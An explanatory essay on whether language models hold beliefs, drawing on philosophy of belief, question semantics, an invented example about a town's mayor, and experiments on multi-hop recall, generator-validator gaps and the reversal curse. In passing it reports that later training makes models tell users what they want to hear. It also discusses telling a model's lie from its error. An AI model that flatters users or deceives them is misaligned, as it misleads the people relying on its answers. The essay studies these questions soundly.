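# Attributing beliefs to AI systems from their answers and from their internal states

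## What it means to ask whether a language model believes something

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These chatbots answer questions about the world, often correctly, and users readily talk about what they know or believe. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such talk is literally true or only a convenient shorthand. The disagreement matters in practice because one model can give conflicting answers, and researchers who examine its inner workings can find signals that fit some of those answers and contradict the rest. Anyone who wants to state what the model believes must then decide which answers and signals count as evidence, and what they are evidence of.

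### Belief, proposition and credence

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case or regard it as true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). This definition is broader than much everyday usage because it implies neither doubt nor reflection. For example, someone who sees a coffee mug on the desk believes that it is there.

People believe propositions, which are what declarative sentences express and can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share the belief. The same proposition can also be the object of hope, fear or desire. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has the war as its goal. Evidence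 that a system represents a proposition therefore does not show what attitude, if any, the system has to it. Belief differs from the other attitudes because a belief is correct only if it is true, a point central to *Are language models rational?* (2024). Someone who believes it is raining when it is not has made a mistake, but someone who merely supposes it for the sake of argument has not.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bets are one way to measure them. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most $0.75 for a bet that pays $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed. A person can have a high credence in something without believing it. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may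 have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still treat the question as unsettled, while flatly believing other things with less confidence.

Most of what people believe is not on their minds at any given moment. Even when asleep, Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France. This is a dispositional belief, one that is inactive but ready for use. An occurrent judgment is active, as when someone thinks of Paris in answer to a quiz question. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they thought otherwise. On Schwitzgebel's account, their occurrent judgment differs from their dispositional belief, and their state lies somewhere between believing and not believing.

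### How a model gets from a prompt to an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training sets the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model first learns to predict the next piece of each passage in a vast collection of text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its responses. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this later stage makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is one reason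 to treat an agreeable "Yes" with some care.

Herrmann and Levinstein follow the prompt "New Orleans is in" through a finished model. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through the layers in order, and each layer does two things to them. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers at "Orleans" come to reflect the "New" before it, and the numbers at "in" come to reflect the whole prompt. After that, a small network inside the layer processes the numbers at each token separately. At the end of the last layer, the model uses only the numbers at the final token to compute

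P(next token | all the tokens so far),

a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a good model "Louisiana" gets a high probability here and "banana" a very low one. The program picks a token with a relatively high probability, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again on the longer text. A full answer is the product of many such rounds.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. Chalmers connects this difference to the distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes, where dispositional attitudes would be encoded in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. If a model has a standing belief about the capital of France, that belief would be in the weights even when nobody is using the model, and an occurrent judgment would show up in the activations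 as the model processes a particular text. The match is rough, but it suggests that researchers who read activations learn about the model's state during one prompt and need a further step to infer what it believes across prompts.

The model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts unless someone adds a record of them to the text. The probabilities in the formula are for tokens, so a probability of 0.9 for the token "Yes" does not by itself amount to a credence of 0.9 in the proposition under discussion. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no reliable way to get from token probabilities to credences.

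### What a question does to the possibilities

A polar question, such as "Is John going to the party?", calls for a yes or no, while a non-polar or open question, such as "Who is going to the party?", requires the answerer to supply the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* distinguishes the two by how many direct answers they have. A direct answer gives just enough information to answer the question completely. A polar question has two direct answers, while a "who" or "which" question may have indefinitely many.

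The linguists and philosophers Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof turned this contrast into a precise theory in 1984. Their starting point is the set of all possibilities, each a complete way that things might be. A question divides the set into cells, and two possibilities share a cell when the question's true complete answer is the same in both. Every possibility belongs to exactly one cell, which makes the division a partition. Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, state the rule in logical notation. For a question of the form "Who has property P?", it comes to this:

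possibilities w and v share a cell if and only if, for every person x, P(x) is true in w exactly when P(x) is true in v.

Suppose that only John and Mary might go to the party. "Who is going?" then has four cells: both go, only John goes, only Mary goes, or neither goes. "Is John going?" has two. With ten possible guests, "Who is going?" has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, while "Is John going?" still has two.

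In this theory, one question entails another if each cell of the first lies inside a cell of the second, so a complete answer to the first also answers the second. For example, "Who is going to the party?" entails "Is John going to the party?" The second does not entail the first, because knowing that John is going leaves open whether Mary is.

Partitions represent some questions poorly. For example, if Ann and Bill are both coming, it is hard to say whether the complete answer to "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" is that both are coming or only that Bill is coming if Ann is. Simple questions about who holds an office don't have this problem.

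### An invented example: the mayor of Ardale

In this invented example, the town of Ardale has exactly one mayor, and Tom Pell and Ruth Venn are different people. Someone asks a language model three questions, each in a new conversation. The model answers "Tom Pell" to "Who is the mayor of Ardale?", "Yes" to "Is Ruth Venn the mayor of Ardale?", and "Mayor of Ardale" to "What office does Ruth Venn hold?" A researcher also applies a probe, a small separate model trained to read a property such as truth from the language model's activations, and the probe scores the sentence "Ruth Venn is the mayor of Ardale" as true. Repeating the questions gives the same pattern, so an unlucky choice of token does not explain it.

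The partition account shows why the answers "Tom Pell" and "Yes" conflict. Suppose the mayor of Ardale is Pell, Venn or a third candidate. "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" then has three cells, one for each candidate. "Is Ruth Venn the mayor of Ardale?" has two, a "Yes" cell in which Venn is mayor and a "No" cell in which either of the others is. "Tom Pell" picks out a possibility in the "No" cell, so it can't be true together with "Yes". The conflict depends on background facts, because if Ardale had two joint mayors, "Tom Pell" would be an incomplete answer and could be true together with "Yes". Shan and ten Cate allow for this by defining entailment between questions relative to what the speakers take for granted.

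The model may have a single belief, that Ruth Venn is the mayor, and express it badly, just as people sometimes fail to recall a name they would recognise at once. Most of the evidence favours Venn, but a simple count overstates its strength. The two answers and the probe score that support her all come from inputs containing the words "Ruth Venn", and the model answers "Tom Pell" to the one question that leaves her name out.

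A model that gives inconsistent answers may have two conflicting beliefs. Inconsistency alone does not rule out belief, since people also contradict themselves when they see the same problem framed in different ways (Smolin and Wilder, 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*).

A model may also have no belief on the matter at all. Millière and Buckner mention unstable answers across prompts as a reason to doubt that models have stable states of the relevant sort. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges caution with the word "belief" for broader reasons. In Shanahan's view, the word applies most naturally to embodied creatures whose behaviour changes with what they find out about the world, and a simple text-only chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water. The need for caution lessens as developers add capabilities such as visual input.

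Neither a language model's correct answers nor its training objective is enough to settle whether it has beliefs. One argument holds that models know the capital of France because they can name it, and that they therefore have beliefs, since knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* rejects this as too simple, because whether a model has any internal state that amounts to a belief is what is in dispute. The opposite argument is that a model only predicts the next token and so believes nothing. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the case to evolution, which favoured reproductive success and still produced creatures that track the truth in some domains.

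Part of the difficulty is deciding which evidence should carry more weight when the probe and an answer disagree. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend examining a model's internal states, because its behaviour is limited and its internal numbers can be inspected. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider the internal methods too fragile and want to ground interpretation in behaviour. Their disagreement reflects rival theories of belief, some of which identify belief with stored representations and others with patterns of action.

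Another question is who or what would hold the belief. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates, including the underlying model, a single running instance of it, and the model while it takes on a particular persona. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours an entity tied to one conversation's thread of memory, and attributes "quasi-beliefs" to it. If that is right, the Ardale answers come from three such entities that share one set of weights. The clash between "Tom Pell" and "Yes" would then look more like a disagreement between separate entities than confusion within one.

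### Telling a lie from an error

Suppose Ruth Venn is the mayor, and the model answers "Tom Pell" when asked who the mayor is. The answer is false, but not necessarily a lie. It is an error if the model has no belief about the matter or believes that Pell is the mayor. The same answer is a lie if the model believes that Venn is the mayor and gives Pell's name to mislead. Smolin and Wilder note that evaluators already presuppose beliefs when they define and measure deception, and Herrmann and Levinstein give detecting deception as one reason to measure beliefs.

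A lie is normally an assertion, but many utterances are not. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference through a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore raised in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. A pupil who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 language models whether such remarks made sense. The models accepted them more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud than when she was asserting it, by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the difference between reading aloud and asserting was only 6 points with reasoning on and 15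 with it off.

The models can thus distinguish assertion from recitation in a story about somebody else. This doesn't show that their own answers are assertions, and philosophers still dispute whether a model can assert anything. If the "Yes" about Ruth Venn is closer to a line read from a worksheet, it is not direct testimony about what the model believes, even if it is true.

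## Explicit belief, implicit belief and what a believer's beliefs entail

Nobody in the Ardale example asked the model whether Tom Pell is *not* the mayor. If Ruth Venn is the mayor and Ardale has only one, then Pell isn't. But people often have beliefs that entail an answer to a question without having any belief about the answer itself, so the model may believe that Venn is the mayor and still have no belief about whether Pell is.

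Someone who has learned that there are eight planets probably has a representation with that content stored in memory, which makes the belief explicit. The same person also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody plausibly stores a separate representation for each. Similarly, almost any adult would agree at once that no zebra wears an overcoat, though hardly anyone has stored that thought. Philosophers call such beliefs implicit, because the believer has not stored them but can readily infer them from what she has stored.

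Other consequences are too hard for the believer to work out. The rules of arithmetic settle whether a given 500-digit number is prime, but a pupil who has learned and accepted them is unlikely ever to work out the answer with a pencil. If the number is prime, her beliefs entail that it is, but it would be odd to say that she believes it. A computer with a suitable program could work it out quickly, so which consequences count as readily available depends on the reasoner as well as on the logic.

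Psychologists use "implicit" differently. For them, an implicit memory improves someone's performance on a task without conscious recollection, as when a person relearns a forgotten list of word pairs faster than a new one. A person can usually state an implicit belief, in the philosophers' sense, as soon as somebody asks.

### Where philosophers draw the line

Daniel Dennett proposed that a person implicitly believes whatever she can quickly derive from her explicit beliefs. On this view, the boundary between explicit and implicit belief is fairly sharp, since a representation is either in memory or not. But how quickly someone can derive something is a matter of degree, so the boundary between implicit belief and no belief is blurred. Hartry Field raised this difficulty in 1978, as did William Lycan in 1986.

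In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman similarly counted among implicit beliefs those that are easy to infer from explicit ones. Someone who explicitly believes that the earth has exactly one sun implicitly believes that it doesn't have two or three. Harman also argued that people should not clutter their minds with trivial consequences, which helps explain why they leave so many of these consequences unstored.

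Mark Crimmins suggested in 1992 that someone tacitly believes a proposition when it is as if she believed it explicitly. We can apply this test by looking at how she thinks and acts, without identifying the premises she would reason from. The test suits the zebra case, where people would be astonished to meet a counterexample but might struggle to say which stored belief rules it out.

A test based on behaviour may also count too many things as beliefs. Dennett describes a chess computer that almost always tries to get its queen out early. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, but none amounts to "get the queen out early", and the rule can't be swiftly derived from them. The pattern emerges when the program runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that if a pattern like this is enough for belief, stored representations no longer matter much to the theory, which risks becoming the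 view that belief is a matter of behaviour.

Robert Audi counts fewer things as beliefs than Dennett does. *Belief, faith, and acceptance* (Audi, 2007) takes dispositional beliefs to be already in memory, and *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (Audi, 1994) contrasts them with a mere readiness to form a belief. For example, most people have never compared the weights of a teapot and a postage stamp, but they answer immediately when asked which is heavier. By Dennett's test, they already believed that the teapot is heavier, while by Audi's they were only disposed to believe it until the question came up.

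Both accounts predict the same quick answer, so we can't use the answer to tell which is right. The difference between the accounts affects how to interpret any test of a language model, because a question may create the belief that the tester hoped to detect.

### Why full closure makes every believer omniscient

A set of beliefs is closed under entailment if it contains everything that its members entail, separately or together. The best-known formal model of belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's work in 1962, has closure built into it. It represents a person's beliefs by a set W, which contains every possible world compatible with what she believes. She believes p if p is true in every world in W. The rest follows in four steps:

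1. Suppose that she believes p, and that p entails q.
2. Because she believes p, p is true in every world in W.
3. Because p entails q, q is true in every world where p is true.
4. So q is true in every world in W, which means that she believes q.

These steps work however hard it is to get from p to q. They also work for several premises at once, since all her beliefs are true in each world in W. Logical truths hold in every possible world, so she believes all of them whatever else she thinks. The model therefore implies that everyone is logically omniscient, and so that the pupil believes the right answer about every 500-digit number.

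Even one easy inference generates infinitely many beliefs. "p or q" is true whenever p is true, so anyone who believes p believes "p or q" for every q. A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France would also believe that either Paris is the capital of France or zebras wear overcoats. Chalmers thinks this arguably holds for an AI system's dispositional beliefs, in which case nobody could write a complete log of its attitudes.

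Requiring swift derivability does not exclude these odd disjunctions, because each is one short step from p. It does exclude the remote theorems, provided that the derivation starts from explicit beliefs. If derivations could also start from implicit beliefs, a long proof made up of easy steps would bring every theorem back in.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, respond to the problem of logical omniscience by dividing a believer's information according to the circumstances in which she can use it. Another response is to distinguish two notions of belief and hold that only one is closed under entailment.

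### Levesque's logic

Levesque (1984) takes the second approach in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*. The logic has one operator for explicit belief, B, and one for implicit belief, L. Implicit belief here is much broader than in Dennett's account. It covers everything that follows from the explicit beliefs, however remotely, and so corresponds to what is merely entailed.

Explicit belief is defined with situations instead of possible worlds. A possible world settles every proposition one way or the other. A situation can leave a proposition undecided, and it can even make one both true and false. If S is the set of situations that fit what the believer explicitly believes, then:

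Bp holds if and only if every situation in S makes p true.

Lp holds if and only if p is true in every possible world that agrees with some situation in S.

Whatever someone believes explicitly she also believes implicitly, but only implicit belief (L) is closed under entailment; explicit belief (B) is not. Suppose a believer explicitly believes that Venn is the mayor, and that either Venn is not the mayor or Pell is not. Together these entail that Pell is not the mayor. But S may include a situation in which "Venn is the mayor" is both true and false and Pell's position is undecided. Both of her beliefs are true in that situation, the second because "Venn is not the mayor" is true there, but "Pell is not the mayor" is not. She can therefore explicitly believe both premises without explicitly believing the conclusion.

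This blocks omniscience, but it explains the believer's failure strangely. It says she misses the conclusion because her beliefs allow for a contradictory situation, when the more natural explanation is that she hasn't put the two premises together. The logic also still gives her unlimited disjunctive beliefs. Any situation that makes p true also makes "p or q" true, so Bp implies B(p or q) for every q.

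Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. They also introduced a logic with awareness, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. In this logic, someone who has never heard of zebras cannot explicitly believe a disjunction that mentions both Paris and zebras. She can still explicitly believe endless disjunctions built from concepts she has.

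If someone explicitly believes both p and not-p, every situation in S is contradictory and no possible world agrees with any of them. The condition for L then holds trivially, so she implicitly believes every proposition, and a list of what her beliefs entail is useless.

### What "stored" could mean in a neural network

The idea of storage is clearest on Jerry Fodor's view, in which thinking consists of manipulating sentences in an internal language and a belief is a sentence stored in the right place. A language model's weights are numbers, with no sentence among them about who the mayor of Ardale is. The weights could still store a fact in a less literal way.

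A fact could count as stored if training has encoded it in the weights. But every answer a model gives depends on its weights, including answers it works out for the first time, so the test must be more specific than whether the weights produce the answer. Such a test may be hard to find. For example, a map with a mountain north of a river represents their distance, their direction and much else in one drawing, and it makes little sense to ask which of these facts the mapmaker stored and which follow from the others. If a model's knowledge were organised like a single map, the line between explicit and implicit belief would mostly disappear. But the Ardale answers don't seem to come from a single map, because it is hard to see how one map could represent inconsistent beliefs.

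Counting only what is active would leave the model with occurrent judgments and no standing beliefs. Activity can also come from the prompt. The researcher who applied the probe to "Ruth Venn is the mayor of Ardale" supplied that proposition.

A third option is to attribute beliefs based on what the model can quickly compute, without requiring that it store them. "Quickly" can have a fairly definite meaning for language models, more so than for people. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and if it must answer immediately, it cannot write down an intermediate result and use it later. Researchers can therefore compare what a model can do with and without written reasoning, which is hard to do with a person's silent thoughts.

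Elga and Rayo use a comparison from Rohit Parikh to defend a similar indifference to whether information is stored. Some people who order a book care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller had a copy in the warehouse or printed one on demand. In the same way, someone who wants to explain an agent's behaviour may care only whether the agent can use a piece of information when needed. Field made much the same point in 1978.

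Whether a model stores a conclusion or works it out from its premises each time matters more after a premise is corrected. Once the model learns of the change, it should give the new conclusion if it works it out each time, but it might go on giving the old one if it has stored it separately.

### Two-step questions without written reasoning

To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", someone who hasn't memorized the answer has to identify the director and then recall the year that person was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and each hop uses one fact. Such questions test whether a model that has two facts can also readily access a simple consequence of them.

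In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. They removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct link between two entities that were supposed to be several steps apart. When testing memory, they scored a model only on chains for which it had correctly answered a separate question about each fact. With reasoning turned off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of the two-step questions correctly. At four or more steps, none got more than 12% right.

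The models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, so that memory could not help, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94% of the three-step ones. But at six steps, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% and the other two models were at chance. When the prompt gave the facts with the real names, accuracy at six steps was 36–71%, so the models benefited from having both the prompt and their memory to draw on.

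Models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the prompt states them. *ImplicitHop* also gave 15 models a random network of 50–60 points as a list of links. The models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did poorly on an even simpler task. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. The best models scored about 50%, where random guessing would score 33.3%, although they answered at least 99% of the corresponding one-step questions correctly. These models are far smaller than the largest in *ImplicitHop*, and *Physics of Language Models* describes two-step reasoning as emerging late.

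A correct answer from memory is harder to interpret. The training text may have included a sentence that gave the birth year of the director of *Jaws* outright, in which case the model did not need to combine two facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them also appeared in two-step examples.

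The model eventually answered new two-step questions perfectly when both facts came from the group it had practised combining. When the second fact came from outside that group, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model had learned that fact in isolation. When the first fact came from outside it, accuracy suffered much less and rose later in training.

The researchers traced the failure to how the layers split the task. On a two-step question, the lower layers correctly identified the middle item, such as the director in the *Jaws* example. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about that item using its internal representation. Training on single facts had not trained them to do this, because the lower layers found the answer during that training and the upper layers only had to turn it into output. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the single facts in this internal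 form, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially without any new two-step examples. Another remedy was to use the same weights for the lower and upper halves of the network, so that the model could apply the same lookup twice.

The same gap appears in other experiments. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) studied questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" about people in a set of 100,000 individuals. For people in a held-out group, the baseline models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy. But even when a model could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, it almost never combined the two facts to answer the question.

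Reusing weights does not always enable a model to combine two facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token of a text, as is normal for language models, instead of only the answers. They tested the models on two-step questions whose middle item, which links the two facts, had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard model and two designs that loop through the same layers answered almost none of these questions. Zhang and Chen then built a looped design that passes the middle item to the second loop in the same form as an ordinary input word. When this model was trained on every token, its accuracy on these questions rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts during the decline.

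These failures are strong evidence against treating a model's beliefs as closed under entailment. They also count against a version of Dennett's test that measures swiftness by the number of logical steps. In the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the questions the model got right were no simpler than the ones it got wrong, but they used the second fact in a role the model had practised. Nobody could have predicted from the stored facts and logic alone which consequences would be available to the model.

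The failures may even cast doubt on whether the model believes the single facts. On many accounts, a belief has to be available for reasoning as well as for recitation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that someone who believes it is raining is typically disposed to treat this as true in any inference where it is relevant. A model that can state someone's birthday but cannot use it one step later has only part of that disposition. This doesn't seem to be enough reason to deny the belief altogether, since people also overlook obvious consequences of what they know, but it is a reason not to treat a correct one-step answer as conclusive evidence of belief.

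Success is also limited evidence, because it shows only that a consequence is available to the model under the conditions of the test. Determining whether the model derived the consequence or had stored it requires a controlled training set or an examination of the model's internal states.

### Does the model believe that Tom Pell is not the mayor?

If the model believes that Venn is the mayor of Ardale, that Ardale has only one mayor, and that Pell and Venn are different people, its beliefs entail that Pell is not the mayor. But the model also named Pell when asked who the mayor was. If that answer also expresses a belief, the model's beliefs are inconsistent, and they entail that Pell is the mayor, that he isn't, and every other claim. Entailment is therefore informative only once we have decided which answers reflect what the model believes.

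There is no evidence that the model explicitly believes that Pell is not the mayor. Text about a town usually names the person who holds an office and seldom lists the people who don't. A high probe score for the sentence about Venn does not show that the model has stored a separate sentence about Pell.

The case for implicit belief depends on how the model would answer "Is Tom Pell the mayor of Ardale?", and nobody has yet obtained that answer. A researcher could ask the question in a new conversation with written reasoning turned off. In separate conversations, the researcher could check whether the model says that Ardale has one mayor and that Pell and Venn are different people, much as Detkov and colleagues checked each single fact. A "No" about Pell would show that the information is available for that question, though on Audi's account the model may have formed the belief only when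 asked. A "Yes" could mean either that the model failed to combine the facts about Venn or that it has a competing belief that Pell is the mayor.

The existing answers are some evidence against implicit belief. A model with ready access to the fact that Pell is not the mayor should not have named him when asked who the mayor is. It might still reach the right conclusion if it could first write "Ruth Venn is the mayor, and there is only one." But that sentence would then be part of the text it was processing, and the *ImplicitHop* results show that models combine facts in the prompt far more reliably than facts in memory. The model might therefore work out the conclusion from the written premise without having believed it beforehand.

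## How yes/no questions and open questions get different answers

The Ardale model answered "Yes" to the yes/no question about Ruth Venn and "Tom Pell" to the open question, though both questions concern the same fact. For the yes/no question, the model only has to evaluate a name it has been given, whereas for the open question it has to retrieve one. Every other name it associates with Ardale or with mayors is then a competing candidate.

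Computer scientists call a model that produces answers a generator and one that judges proposed answers a validator. The same language model can do both. It has a generator-validator gap if it rejects an answer that it would give, or accepts one that it would hardly ever give. Some gap is unsurprising, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, checking a completed sudoku usually takes less time than filling one in.

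### Measuring the gap

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measured the gap with pairs of prompts. For the pair "poodle" and "mammal", the generator prompt is "A poodle is a kind of" and the validator prompt is "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" Each prompt gets a score in log-odds:

validator score = log( P(Yes) / P(No) )

generator score = log( P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)) )

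P(Yes) and P(No) include variants such as lowercase "yes", and P(answer) is the probability of the answer's first token. A score of 0 means even odds. The two scores for a pair need not be equal, since the model spreads its probability over many possible words when the prompt is open. The researchers measure whether the scores rise and fall together across many pairs, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

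Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. But when researchers ranked all their examples by how likely the model was to produce the answer itself, "mammal" for "poodle" came only 554th. The opposite happens with olives. "Fruit" is the model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

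Across all the category questions, the correlation between the model's scores in the two forms was 0.76. Much of that comes from the model giving low scores to wrong answers in both forms. Among correct answers alone, the correlation was 0.55. It was only 0.33 for correct synonyms and 0.19 for correct answers to trivia questions.

A low correlation does not show that the model holds different beliefs as a generator and as a validator. "Dog" completes "A poodle is a kind of" more naturally than "mammal" does, though both are true. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) allows for this in its account of how the two roles should be related, since a generator may favor some answers even when a validator rates them all as likely.

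The olive pattern can also come from a single set of credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 that Venn is the mayor of Ardale, 0.35 that Pell is, and 0.25 that someone else is. Its best answer to "Who is the mayor?" is "Ruth Venn", but its best answer to "Is Ruth Venn the mayor?" is "No", because it is 60% confident that she isn't. The answers in the Ardale example are the reverse, and these credences can't explain them, because if the model were confident enough in Venn to answer "Yes", she would also be its best answer to the open question.

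Training can make a model's answers to yes/no and open questions agree more without making the model more accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to rank answers in the same order when judging them as when generating them. For Gemma-2-2B on trivia, this raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.19 to 0.57. But the share of correct answers the model accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and correct answers also fell far down its ranking of possible replies to the open questions. Agreement between the two forms is therefore weak evidence of knowledge when a model has been trained to agree with itself.

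### Whether better models have a smaller gap

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *UQ* that as models improved, their accuracy at judging answers rose faster than their accuracy at producing them, which widened the gap. They gave a series of models 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and asked each model to judge the other models' answers. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, answered about 20% of the questions correctly and judged answers with 65% accuracy.

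The two percentages are hard to compare, because a validator can score well without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In another test by Nie and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 500 answers with a simple prompt and was right about only 21.6% of them. The published figures imply that 65 of the answers were correct and that Claude approved 445. A program that always said "No" would have scored 87%, higher than the 85.4% of the most accurate validator in the researchers' main comparison. They also found that o3 was a better validator than Gemini 2.5 Pro but a worse generator, so neither skill is a reliable measure of the other. These models and percentages are now old, but the two kinds of score are still hard to compare.

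For simple facts, the gap may depend on how often the fact appeared in training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a robust gap in experiments with invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. This may be why earlier researchers found no gap when they tested the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

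Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model has never learned from facts it has learned but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten tasks for each. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

Two tasks test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it gets much the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name. Four tasks test recall with open questions and no passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for the item that comes later in the source text (here, the bassist), and two are reverse questions, which ask for the earlier one (the band).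 For each type, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is more conversational. The last four tasks test recognition by making the recall questions multiple-choice, with four options.

The researchers collected eight responses to each task and calculated a grade:

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

They say a model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks, and knows it if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. They tested 13 models with and without thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning before answering). They always turned thinking off for the encoding tests, so that a model couldn't work out a fact it had not stored. The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of facts.

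| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98 | 72 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 62 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 57 | 76 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76 | 37 | 46 |
| Gemma3-1b | 14 | 1 | 2 |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models rarely lack a fact and more often fail to recall it. Part of this difference comes from their definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, whether of encoding or recall, and the tests are independent. It would pass at least one of two encoding tests 99% of the time, but all four recall tests only 66% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect because real tests of one fact are not independent, but it shows that the first two columns would differ even if open questions were no harder than completing the passage.

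Other comparisons in the study don't have this problem. One compares facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. The same definitions apply to both groups, so they can't explain why obscurity reduces recall so much more than encoding.

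GPT-5 also did better on direct questions than on reverse ones, passing both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. But the models could often pick out an answer that they couldn't produce. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It added 19 points to GPT-5's score on reverse questions and 12 to its score on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not otherwise know, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also made these models' correct answers more consistent across the eight responses, which counts against the idea that it only gave them more chances to guess. The model may be writing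 down related details that lead it to the answer, much as a person remembers a name by thinking about where they heard it. It might instead be inferring the answer from other facts. The researchers think this is less likely because the questions need only one fact, but their results don't rule it out.

### The reversal curse

The difference between direct and reverse questions was once much larger. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent for 79% of them. They then asked it to name the child of each of those parents. GPT-4 was right only 33% of the time, even though they counted a question as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

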